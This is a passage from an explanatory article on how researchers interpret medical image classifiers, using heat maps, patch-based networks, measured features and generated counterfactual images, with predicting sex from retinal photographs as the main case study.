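The maps disagree even though we fully understand how this network works. The gradient map gives pixels 1 and 3 the same value because it measures sensitivity, not how much each pixel contributes to the score. Grad-CAM omits the evidence against "male". The occlusion maps disagree about pixel 2 because covering it with grey raises the score and covering it with black lowers it. Black is evidence for "female" in this network, so covering a pixel with black adds information as well as removing some.

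### A location is not a feature

These maps do not show that the network responds to brightness above and below 0.5. A network that detected a red tint or a sharp edge at pixel 1 could produce the same map. Similarly, maps that highlight the optic disc do not show whether the network uses its colour, shape, texture or vessels.

Maps for different attributes can highlight the same places. In *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, the maps for age are strongest at the macula and on the side of the optic disc nearest the temple. Age and sex presumably affect these structures differently, but the location alone doesn't show how.

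In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict sex from 2,967 photographs of eyes with diabetic damage. The men and women were matched for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. The better network had an AUROC of 0.75. Its heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outlying vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may be more prone to swelling of the macula and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels. They acknowledge, however, that the maps do not identify which lesions or other features the network uses, so the suggestion needs separate evidence.

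People find it hard to judge from heat maps what matters to a network, even with ordinary photographs. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used maps to judge which of two concepts was more important to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024), Müller reviewed 68 user studies and found that heat maps sometimes helped people but often made no difference or made them do worse. The maps helped less often when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI.

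### Does the map depend on what the network has learned?

A heat map from a trained network should look different from one from a network with random weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until the whole network was random. After each step, they compared the new maps with the originals.

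Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to make it sharper, also barely changed. Some other methods' maps changed in a way that is easy to miss. With integrated gradients, which add up gradients as the image fades in from black, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original.

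In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks had learned nothing about how images relate to labels, yet several methods still produced maps that traced the objects plausibly. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced similar pictures.

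Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the first test rewards any map that changes, so pure noise gets an excellent score. They add that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, a faithful map will leave it blank both before and after randomisation. They also found that Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients when they covered the highlighted areas and measured the effect on the network's output.

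The first objection means that passing the test proves little. The second is not a defense of Guided Backpropagation, because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. It may have succeeded in the covering test because the strongest edges in photographs of objects usually belong to the object, so a map of edges will often mark pixels that matter.

The strongest edges in a retinal photograph are the vessels and the rim of the optic disc. Delavari and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM for both healthy and diabetic eyes, so the crisp vessels and disc rims in their maps may reflect the photograph more than the network. The broad location in the maps can still come from the Grad-CAM half of the calculation.

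*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem is wider. It describes networks trained to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it never appeared in training. The shortcut clearly affected the first group of networks, whose AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

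In the heat maps from all five methods tested, pixels in the watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance, whatever the training condition. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, but its usefulness in training explained only 2% or 3%. Much of the watermark's effect came from brightness. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels, adding a watermark mostly lowered the area's importance with three of the five methods.

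The watermark may have deserved some importance even when it was new to the network, because it slightly changed the predictions. The experiment also did not include Grad-CAM or occlusion. Still, the optic disc is usually the brightest part of a retinal photograph and has a sharp rim, so many methods would probably highlight it even if the network made little use of it.

Researchers can test a heat map by removing the regions it marks as important and measuring how quickly the network's confidence falls. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods this way on breast MRI scans and found that the result depends heavily on how the regions are removed. When they painted regions black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order 0.355 (lower is better), so the maps seemed little better than random. When they made the network skip the regions,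 the best method scored 0.336 and a random order 0.512. Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The network was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports that each of the medical vision-language models it examined, which handle both images and text, failed at least one of three tests of its heat maps. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. But two of the tests compare the maps with areas that radiologists have marked. Nobody can mark the right area for an attribute that experts cannot see, so only the third test, which involves covering parts of the image, could be used.

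### Can a map reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

Even a map that depends on the network is useful only if people can recognise the cue in it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cue appeared only with one class, such as hands of children before puberty. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. For a normal network, the limit was 10%.

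The table shows how closely the maps for hand X-rays with a tag resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and two unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
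| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

A person who suspects that the network relies on the tag can therefore find the tag in the map, but the map may also highlight the tag when the network ignores it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

People who don't suspect the tag may only look at maps of images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps from the two kinds of network and concluded that they would not alert anyone to the problem. The evidence is less clear-cut, because for three of the four methods the maps did differ on hand X-rays, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a user normally has no clean network for comparison and would not know what the difference meant.

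They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. Without any explanation, the median rating for a defective network was 4 out of 5. With heat maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible cues. The maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but they did not reject the network. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had both the warning and a different tool, which tests concepts chosen in advance.

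In a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) showed that the maps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from a heat map which kind of network had produced it. On simple pictures of shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image. But it had learned from labelled maps of networks with the same cue. For the retina, nobody can supply such examples without already knowing what the network uses. A second network used to read heat maps would also need to be explained.

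### Networks that add up evidence from small patches

Another approach is to build the network so that its heat map is part of the calculation. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced BagNets, which score every small patch of an image separately and average the scores. The map of patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed. The right category was among the network's top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and for 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels.

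Because the network scores each patch separately, researchers can collect the highest-scoring ones and look for what they have in common. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background, because people often photograph the fish while holding it up. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes a similar success with a BagNet that had to tell closed outlines from open ones, a task that seems to require seeing the whole shape. The BagNet was right almost 90% of the time, and its heat map showed that it often recognised an open outline by the loose end of a short line.

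The method also works well for eye disease. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a BagNet to detect early diabetic damage in retinal photographs, using patches that each covered about 0.4% of the photograph. Its AUROC was 0.904, similar to an ordinary network's, and 96% of the regions it highlighted contained damage that ophthalmologists had marked, such as tiny bleeds. Highlighting these regions also helped doctors screen faster and recognise mild cases. Location is nearly enough here because an ophthalmologist who looks at the highlighted spot can name what is there.

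Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) used a BagNet with patches of 33 by 33 pixels to predict sex from retinal photographs. It did about as well as Inception-v3, a standard network that can combine information from the whole photograph. A network can therefore predict sex from local features alone, without measuring, for example, the distance between the optic disc and the macula. Standard networks may still rely on other features.

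Most of the evidence came from the optic disc, where it was mainly male, and the macula, where it was mainly female. The labels "male" and "female" are partly arbitrary, so this pattern is not necessarily a discovery about anatomy. Nearly every photograph shows both regions, and the network could add a fixed amount to every disc's score and subtract it from every macula's without changing its predictions for those photographs. Predicting sex depends on discs or maculas scoring differently in men and women, and a region's average score does not show that difference.

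The same caution applies to the maps of diabetic eyes. They show the same split between macula and disc that Ilanchezian and colleagues found in a study that was not about diabetes, so the split is weak evidence that the disease itself differs between the sexes.

Ilanchezian and colleagues also compared the patches themselves. Those from men's and women's eyes differed in degree and frequency rather than in kind. There was no single feature that someone could name, like the fingers behind the tench. We would expect this if the network adds up many weak cues. The BagNet narrows the search to small areas, but within each patch it is an ordinary deep network, and we still don't know what it detects there.

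### The Bonn experiments

Dieck and colleagues in Bonn identified the same regions using occlusion maps. They moved grey squares of different sizes across 120 retinal photographs and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did in about half.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports lower accuracy on London patients with foveal disease. This is some independent evidence that the macula matters to the prediction.

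Dieck and colleagues then looked for what mattered in these regions. They saw no structural difference at the centre of the macula, so they considered its size, its shape and its distance from the disc. They drew boxes around the fovea and the disc in 15,000 photographs and tested whether the positions, areas and distances separated men from women, but the two groups overlapped heavily. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and with high scores, they noticed the vessels branching out from the disc and found that the angles between them correlated with sex.

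The heat maps helped the researchers decide where to look, but they found the angles by eye and confirmed them by measurement. The network could also have used features that they did not find. They had evened out the colours of the photographs before training, so the maps could reveal little about colour differences between the sexes.

One of their experiments tested a proposed cause directly. In each cell of most women, one of the two X chromosomes is inactive, and which one varies from cell to cell. This might leave a faint mosaic in the retina. The researchers gave their network 36 photographs of people with Turner syndrome, who are female but have only one X chromosome and so no mosaic. The network classified 33 of them as female. It can evidently recognise a woman's eye without the mosaic, a finding no heat map could have established.

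### When a heat map is worth making

Heat maps work best when the suspected cue is visible and confined to one place, like the lettering on the COVID-19 X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) advise making the map from images that contain the cue, and for the class the cue is thought to indicate. A map can highlight a conspicuous mark that the network ignores, so the next step is to remove the mark, or add it to other images, and see whether the prediction changes.

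A single heat map is much less useful when the cue is faint or spread across the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises the usual practice of inspecting maps one image at a time, which assumes that people can see the cue, and compares maps across models instead.

A map can still suggest where to take measurements. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, maps for sex highlighted the disc, the macula and the larger vessels in retinal photographs. In cross-sectional scans of the eye, they highlighted the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina. Researchers can measure the thickness of the choroid, or the angle between two veins, and compare men with women without using the network.

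## Measuring candidate features and teaching them to experts: the case of sex in the retina

In Vancouver, Delavari and colleagues used heat maps and other pictures made from a trained network only to get ideas about how male and female retinas might differ. They turned these ideas into measurements, tested them on photographs that had never been given to the network, and taught the confirmed differences to ophthalmologists.

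### From pictures to fourteen predictions

Delavari and colleagues trained their network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. It predicted the sex of new patients with an AUROC of 0.73 on photographs from Vancouver General Hospital and 0.66 on a public collection from many clinics. Poplin and colleagues had reached 0.97 with about 540 times as many photographs, so Delavari's network had probably learned only part of the signal.

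The researchers then looked at heat maps and at photographs that a program had changed step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The male versions gained thick, tube-like structures that resembled vessels. Their optic discs became sharper, while those in the female versions faded. In the study's preprint, Delavari and colleagues also describe a dark ring that appeared around the disc in the male versions.

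The researchers turned these impressions into 14 predictions that a computer could check, for example that men's eyes have more vessel branches and a darker area around the disc. One program marked the vessels, and another reduced them to thin lines and counted the junctions and end points (nodes) and the segments between them (branches). To measure darkness, the researchers adjusted all photographs to the same overall brightness and then averaged the pixels in a ring around the disc. They also measured the disc's area relative to its distance from the fovea, because the disc looks smaller in a photograph taken at a wider angle.

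### Why the predictions need fresh photographs

If none of the 14 features differed between the sexes, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51% (assuming independent tests). Delavari and colleagues therefore screened all 14 predictions on 100 photographs, then retested nine of them on 400 other photographs, correcting for the number of tests.

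The retest needs different photographs because features that pass the screening tend to have measured separations inflated by chance, and the same photographs would reproduce that inflation. With 50 photographs from each sex, chance typically moves a measured separation up or down by about 0.2, and a feature needed a separation of about 0.33 to pass. A feature with a true separation of 0.25 would pass only about a third of the time, and when it did, its measured separation would average 0.47, almost twice the true value.

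| Measurement | Separation in the first 100 photographs | Separation in the next 400 | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of nodes | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter towards the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
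| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter towards the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Darkness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

All nine separations shrank, and four became too small to confirm. If the researchers had stopped after the first 100 photographs, they would have reported that men have clearly larger optic discs and far more vessel branches. The drop for branches, from 1.07 to 0.27, is larger than chance would normally produce, so the two sets of photographs may also have differed in other ways. In the first set, for instance, the women were on average three years older than the men.

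The confirmed differences are slight. Men's photographs averaged 351 vessel branches and women's 335, while individuals typically differed from the average for their sex by about 60. A random man has more branches than a random woman only about 58% of the time. The preprint and the published article report the same effect sizes, from 0.19 to 0.30.

The five findings also amount to fewer than five separate discoveries, because the number of nodes, the number of branches and the total length all describe how richly the vessels branch. The ring around the disc includes the vessels that cross it, which are dark, so richer branching might account for some of the ring's darkness. In the preprint, the separation for darkness fell from 0.24 to 0.20 when the researchers left out eyes with mild irregularities around the disc, such as a crescent of extra pigment. With fewer photographs, the result then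 fell just short of statistical significance.

The evidence is weakest for total length and vessel coverage. Both only just passed the corrected test, which treated the 400 photographs as independent although they came from 297 people. A person's two eyes resemble each other, so an analysis by person might not have confirmed either feature.

A failed prediction isn't good evidence that the sexes do not differ, because the screening set was small. Delavari and colleagues chose this size so that only the largest effects would pass. But if the signal consists of many weak cues, a small screening set will miss most of them.

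### Teaching the differences

To test whether people can learn to see the differences, Delavari and colleagues recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of a man's retina and a woman's retina side by side and had to pick the man's. They then watched a short presentation on the differences, practised on 50 pairs with feedback, and took another test of 100 pairs without feedback. The training lasted about 15 minutes.

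| | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

The article reports the ophthalmologists' improvement as an effect size of 2.6, which is very large by the usual standards. The figure is so large because it compares the gain of 14 percentage points with the spread of scores between people, which was only about 5 points. It means that almost everyone improved, but it doesn't measure how good they became at the task. After training, participants still picked the wrong photograph in a third of the pairs.

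Because the task used pairs, a score of 66% is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.66. On single photographs, the same skill would give about 61% correct answers, which is still better than the 54% in Dieck and colleagues' online quiz, which taught people to judge the angles between veins.

The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with the sexing of day-old chicks, a task that people thought required long experience. In an earlier experiment, novices who learned a simple distinguishing feature did as well as professionals. The difficulty may therefore be finding the right feature rather than learning to see it. The known retinal features predict sex only weakly, though, so even someone who judged them perfectly would often be wrong.

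The participants may not have relied only on the features they had learned about. If the five confirmed features were independent, adding their squared separations would give a combined AUROC of 0.65. Since they overlap, the true figure must be lower, yet participants scored 66%. With only 100 test pairs this could be luck, but people may also have picked up other cues during practice. Every participant received both the explanation and the practice with feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects; a group that practised without the explanation would have helped. The practice scores are also hard to interpret because they were higher than those afterwards, perhaps because the practice pairs were easier.

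Delavari and colleagues point out that people did about as well as the network. This is consistent with people having learned all the cues the network used, but doesn't prove it, because the two can reach the same score with different cues. Networks trained on far more photographs do much better, so the retina must contain more information about sex than these participants learned to use. Ipek Oruc, who led the research, told the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health that further differences remain to be discovered.

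### Measurements chosen from anatomy

Takehiro Yamashita, Ryo Asaoka and colleagues, a group based at Kagoshima University in Japan, measured features that eye doctors already knew, rather than features drawn from a network's maps. Their 2020 study, which they summarise in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), used photographs of 112 young adults' eyes. The measurements included the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. A statistical program then found the weighted sum of these measurements that best separated men from women.

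The researchers left out one eye at a time, fitted the weights to the others and predicted the sex for the eye they had left out. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.78. Women's retinas were greener and bluer on average, their optic discs were more oval, and the upper artery on the temple side ran closer to the fovea.

Delavari and colleagues object that the study tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so about two could appear to differ between the sexes by chance. This objection is fair for the claims about individual features, but it matters less for the AUROC, because the program predicted sex for eyes it had not used to set the weights. With only 112 eyes, however, the AUROC's margin of error is almost 0.1 in either direction.

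The Japanese group later applied the approach to people aged 40 and over on the island of Kumejima. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* reports that the measurements identified sex correctly in 80.4% of cases, and concludes that the list of features is still insufficient. It also reports that people with more "masculine" retinas tended to have longer eyes, even within each sex, so some of the measured differences may be side effects of eyeball size or shape. The most recent study, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kind of index on 1,653 healthy eyes to look for links with disease and smoking.

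Some differences may also be hard to see in a photograph taken from the front. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to produce cross-sections of the retina, which show its layers and the pit at the fovea. Researchers in Taiwan trained networks on OCT scans of the macula from 2,288 people. They classified sex correctly in up to 85.6% of cases by combining the predictions of several networks.

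They concluded that the shape of the pit distinguishes the sexes better than the thickness of the retina. Their heat maps highlighted the outline of the pit, and networks trained on two scans at or beside its centre did better (75.9%) than those trained on two scans near the edges of the macula (70.5%). Thickness alone gave at most 61.9%, but that figure comes from one cutoff on one measurement in 110 people, so it isn't a fair comparison with networks that received whole scans from thousands of eyes. The researchers did not measure the width or slope of the pit and test how well that predicts sex. The shape of the pit is therefore still a good but untested hypothesis, as Delavari and colleagues' 14 predictions were before they measured anything.

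Other work supports the idea that cross-sections contain more information about sex than photographs do. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a study by Munk and colleagues in which the AUROC was 0.80 for retinal photographs, 0.84 for single OCT cross-sections and 0.90 for three-dimensional scans. If the pit differs between the sexes, that difference could also explain why heat maps of photographs often highlight the macula, where Dieck and colleagues saw no structural difference. A photograph shows the slope of the pit only indirectly, through shading and reflections.

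The findings on vessels are less consistent. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women have thinner maculas even after adjustment for eye length, but that the density of blood flow in the macula does not differ significantly between the sexes. Earlier studies had found a higher density in men, a higher density in women over 60, or no difference. Delavari and colleagues counted the larger vessels across the whole photograph, so these findings don't directly contradict theirs, but they do mean that the result needs confirmation in other groups of patients.

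### What a measured difference proves

Delavari and colleagues showed that vessel branching differs between men and women in their photographs, but not that their network uses this difference. If the network responded only to the width of the main vessels, and eyes with wide vessels also tended to have more branches, the researchers would find a real difference in branching even though the network ignored it.

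The preprint claims that the confirmed differences are the ones the network uses, because the hypotheses came only from the network. That makes the claim more plausible but can't prove it. The pictures made from the network also suggested a larger optic disc in men, which the second set of photographs did not confirm. People also had to interpret the pictures. The male versions showed thick vessels, for example, but none of the 14 predictions was about vessel width itself. Even a random choice of measurements might have included some that differ between the sexes.

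A network may use a feature even when a study finds no difference in it between the sexes. Yamashita and colleagues report that their predictions improved when they included measurements that did not differ significantly between the sexes. Some of these may differ slightly, but the study was too small to detect it. Others may help indirectly. For example, measuring an image's exposure can make a reading of its colour more accurate.

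Researchers could close this gap by changing only the feature in question and giving the new picture to the same network. In the confirmation set, the ring around the disc was darker in men by 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. Researchers could darken the ring by this amount in women's photographs and see whether the score for "male" rises. They should also darken a ring elsewhere on the retina, to check that the network isn't responding to any dark ring. Adding realistic vessel branches would be much harder.

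Dieck and colleagues came close to such a test for colour. When they evened out the colours in the photographs, the predictions overlapped little with those from the originals. Colour therefore seems to matter, but their procedure also increased the contrast of the vessels, so they changed more than one feature.

Researchers could also pair each man's photograph with a woman's that has the same number of branches and see whether the network's AUROC falls. But for weak features, the expected fall is tiny. If Delavari and colleagues' network made full use of an independent feature with a separation of 0.3, matching on that feature would lower its AUROC from 0.73 to about 0.72. That fall would be too small to detect in their test on 240 photographs from Vancouver, which has a margin of error of about 0.06. Changing the picture is a more sensitive test because each photograph serves as its own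 comparison. Delavari and colleagues did neither test.

### Checking the signal against a child's development

Researchers can also check whether a signal appears at the age they would expect from biology. If sex hormones cause a difference, it should be small in young children and grow during puberty. There is no reason to expect this pattern in a trace left by a camera or scanner.

The largest tests of this kind use electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In *Pediatric sex estimation using AI-enabled ECG analysis*, O’Sullivan, Anjewierden and colleagues (2024) trained a network on ECGs of children and teenagers at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. They used one recording from each of 90,133 patients and set aside a tenth of the patients for testing.

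| Age | AUROC for sex |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.65 |
| 8–14 | 0.88 |
| 15–18 | 0.98 |

(The article's abstract gives slightly different figures for the two younger groups, 0.67 and 0.91.) The AUROC rose steeply between the ages of 7 and 14 and levelled off after 15. A network trained only on children under eight did no better on young children, with an AUROC of 0.63, which suggests that the first network's poor result for them was not due to their making up only about a quarter of its training data. Earlier research on adults also found that a network's ECG-based predictions of sex correlate with levels of testosterone and oestradiol.

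O'Sullivan and colleagues did not know which children had reached puberty, so they used age as a substitute. They also had no children's ECGs from other hospitals. Mayo Clinic's *Predicting biological sex across pediatric development with AI-enabled ECG assistance* (2026) addresses the same question and describes the work as validated at several centres. *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* provides further support. It used 29,408 normal ECGs and trained separate models for each age group, with AUROCs ranging from 0.61 in younger children to 0.96 in teenagers and young adults.

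However, those models also predicted sex fairly well in newborns and less well in infants and schoolchildren, so puberty can't be the whole explanation. Hormones may still be involved, since boys have a temporary surge of testosterone in the first months of life, but the study didn't measure it.

The timing supports a biological cause but doesn't identify it, because the size and shape of the chest change along with the heart during puberty, and both affect the trace. *ECG Sex Index in children and adolescents* (2026) applied a model developed for adults to 61,930 children's ECGs. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Routine heart test can track how kids grow and mature* (2026), which is based on that study, suggests that researchers could use ECGs to measure development when they have no data on hormones or puberty. Before relying on such a measure, researchers would need to compare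 it with hormone levels or physical signs of puberty in the same children.

In a much smaller study of the same kind on the retina, Yamashita and colleagues photographed the right eyes of 109 schoolchildren once a year and took 54 measurements from each photograph. The AUROC for predicting sex was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5.

The researchers suggest that the dip at 9.5 might reflect a transition between childhood and adult sex differences. Chance is a simpler explanation, because with so few children both early results are compatible with guessing. An earlier analysis of 119 children from the same group at age 8.5 gave an AUROC of 0.63. The later rise is more convincing, because the increases from 9.5 to 10.5 and from 10.5 to 11.5 were both statistically significant, and the differences in colour and artery position resembled those in young adults. The oval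 disc seen in adult women had not yet appeared.

Girls often start to wear eye make-up at about this age, so timing alone could not rule it out as the cause. But make-up is very unlikely to move an artery closer to the fovea. The children's study has an advantage here over the ECG studies, which give only a network's overall score at each age. Yamashita and colleagues measured named features, so they could see which ones changed as the children grew.

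## Generating altered images that change the prediction

To test whether a network uses the vessels in a photograph, researchers can alter the photograph and see whether the network's score changes. This is more direct than measuring the vessels, which can't prove that the network uses them. A counterfactual image is a version of an image generated to change the model's prediction while ideally keeping everything else the same. For a photograph of a woman's eye, it would show how that eye would have to look for the network to score it as male. The difference between the two images suggests what the network responds to. Unlike a heat map, it shows how a region changed as well as where it is.

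An alteration too small to see can easily change the prediction. Changing it through something that people can see, name and check is harder, so most methods use a second network, called a generator, that has learned what real images look like.

### A generator trained with the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which builds on the image generator StyleGAN2. During training, the generator produces images while another network learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator improves until its images look real. StyleGAN2 produces each image from several thousand numbers, many of which control separate features. Changing one number might open a cat's mouth, and changing another might alter the shape of its ears.

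An ordinary generator of retinal photographs could leave out faint signs of disease, since a picture can look real without them. StylEx therefore uses the classifier to help train the generator, while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. An encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and StylEx adds the classifier's score for that photograph to the list. The generator redraws the photograph from this list. Training penalises the redrawn version if it looks fake, differs from the original, or gets a different score from the classifier.

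After training, a search program raises and lowers each control on many images and records how the classifier's score changes. It keeps the control with the largest average effect, sets aside the images whose score this control changes a lot, and repeats the search on the rest. For each control it keeps, researchers get pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the size of a cat's pupils, and see how much that difference changes the score.

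Delavari and colleagues' altered retinal images changed in many ways at once, and people had to pick out each difference by eye. StylEx is meant to separate the differences automatically.

### Eight classifiers and a panel of experts

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023; published in *eBioMedicine* in 2024). Three classifiers used photographs of the front of the eye from diabetic patients in Los Angeles, three used retinal photographs from UK Biobank, and two used chest X-rays from India and the United States. The team wanted each classifier to have an AUROC above about 0.8, to be sure there was something to explain, but four fell below that, two of them close to 0.7.

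The generator had 5,952 controls. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes, and moved each of the others by four standard deviations on 1,000 images. A control passed if its effect had a consistent direction and it changed the classifier's score by more than 0.15 in roughly 10% of the images of both classes, or 20% of one class. Forty-two controls passed across the eight classifiers.

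A panel then examined 15 of them. It included engineers, social scientists and either a radiologist or ophthalmologists, depending on the images. The panellists watched animations of each change, searched the literature separately and then met to discuss what the change might mean.

| Prediction | AUROC | Change that raises the score | Panel's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
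| | | Dimmer red reflection from the retina | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign |
| | | Thicker eyeliner | Confounder |
| High blood sugar | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly new |
| | | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Selection of patients |
| High systolic pressure | 0.78 | Narrower retinal arteries | Known sign |
| Smoking | 0.71 | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
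| Male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels in the choroid | Opposite of earlier research |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.97 | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign |
| | | Wider centre of the chest, or more prominent aorta | Known sign |
| | | Darker image | Probable confounder |
| Black race | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Cause unclear |
| | | Lower collarbones | Probable confounder |
| | | Smaller upper lungs | Probable confounder |

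(The study's abstract describes the abnormal X-rays as underexposed, but its results and tables say overexposed, which means darker.)

Seven of the 15 changes match what doctors already knew. This is good evidence that the method can find real signs, because nobody had given the generator information about cataract spokes or narrowed arteries.

The eyeliner is the clearest confounder. Women have lower haemoglobin than men on average and wear more eye make-up, so the classifier could use make-up as a sign of sex and sex as a sign of low haemoglobin. Lang and colleagues had also trained this classifier to predict sex and age, and the control that thickened the eyeliner also raised the classifier's score for "female".

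The pale ring around the cornea was harder to explain. Both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age, so the panel expected a thicker ring to raise the score, but the score fell instead. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain in it tend to be healthier.

The position of the collarbones probably reflects how staff took the X-ray. Collarbones appear higher in the bedside view, which was used for 69% of Black patients' X-rays in these data and 75% of other patients'. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in Google's announcement of the study, confirm that the direction of the change in the edited images matches this difference. But a classifier that recognised only the view would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.75 − 0.69)/2 = 0.53, so this confounder explains very little of the classifier's 0.96. The edit shows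 that the classifier responds to the position of the collarbones, but not that this position contributes much to its performance.

Gichoya and colleagues found that a network can predict race without the brightness of the densest bone. Lang and colleagues' classifier still appears to use the bones when they are visible. The panel thought bone density might be involved but could not say whether any difference comes from biology, nutrition or living conditions.

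For sex, the panel suspected that pigmentation or short-sightedness might differ between the men and women in UK Biobank, since earlier studies of the choroid suggested the opposite. But the article also offers pigmentation as a possible new difference between the sexes. Nobody has measured pigmentation in these photographs to determine which explanation is right.

### What the panel could not interpret

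Lang and colleagues report that the animations could show a subtle change that none of the experts could clearly describe or explain. They don't say how many of the 42 controls produced such changes, and the panel never discussed 27 of the controls. It considered one of the six for sex and three of the nine for race.

One expert in each field had chosen the 15 for being clear, distinct and realistic, which included looking physiologically plausible. This was a sensible way to use the panel's time, but it makes the classifiers look easier to interpret than they are. If part of the signal for sex is something no ophthalmologist has a name for, this selection would tend to remove it.

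Large edits also exaggerate what each control contributes, so a cue that looks dramatic in an animation may have little effect on predictions from real photographs. In the earlier example, 113 independent cues, each with d = 0.25, together give an AUROC of 0.97. If a network combines them perfectly and gives one photograph a 50% probability of "male", moving a single cue by four standard deviations raises this to 73%. Moving it by a quarter of a standard deviation, the difference between the average man and the average woman, raises it to less than 52%.

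### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

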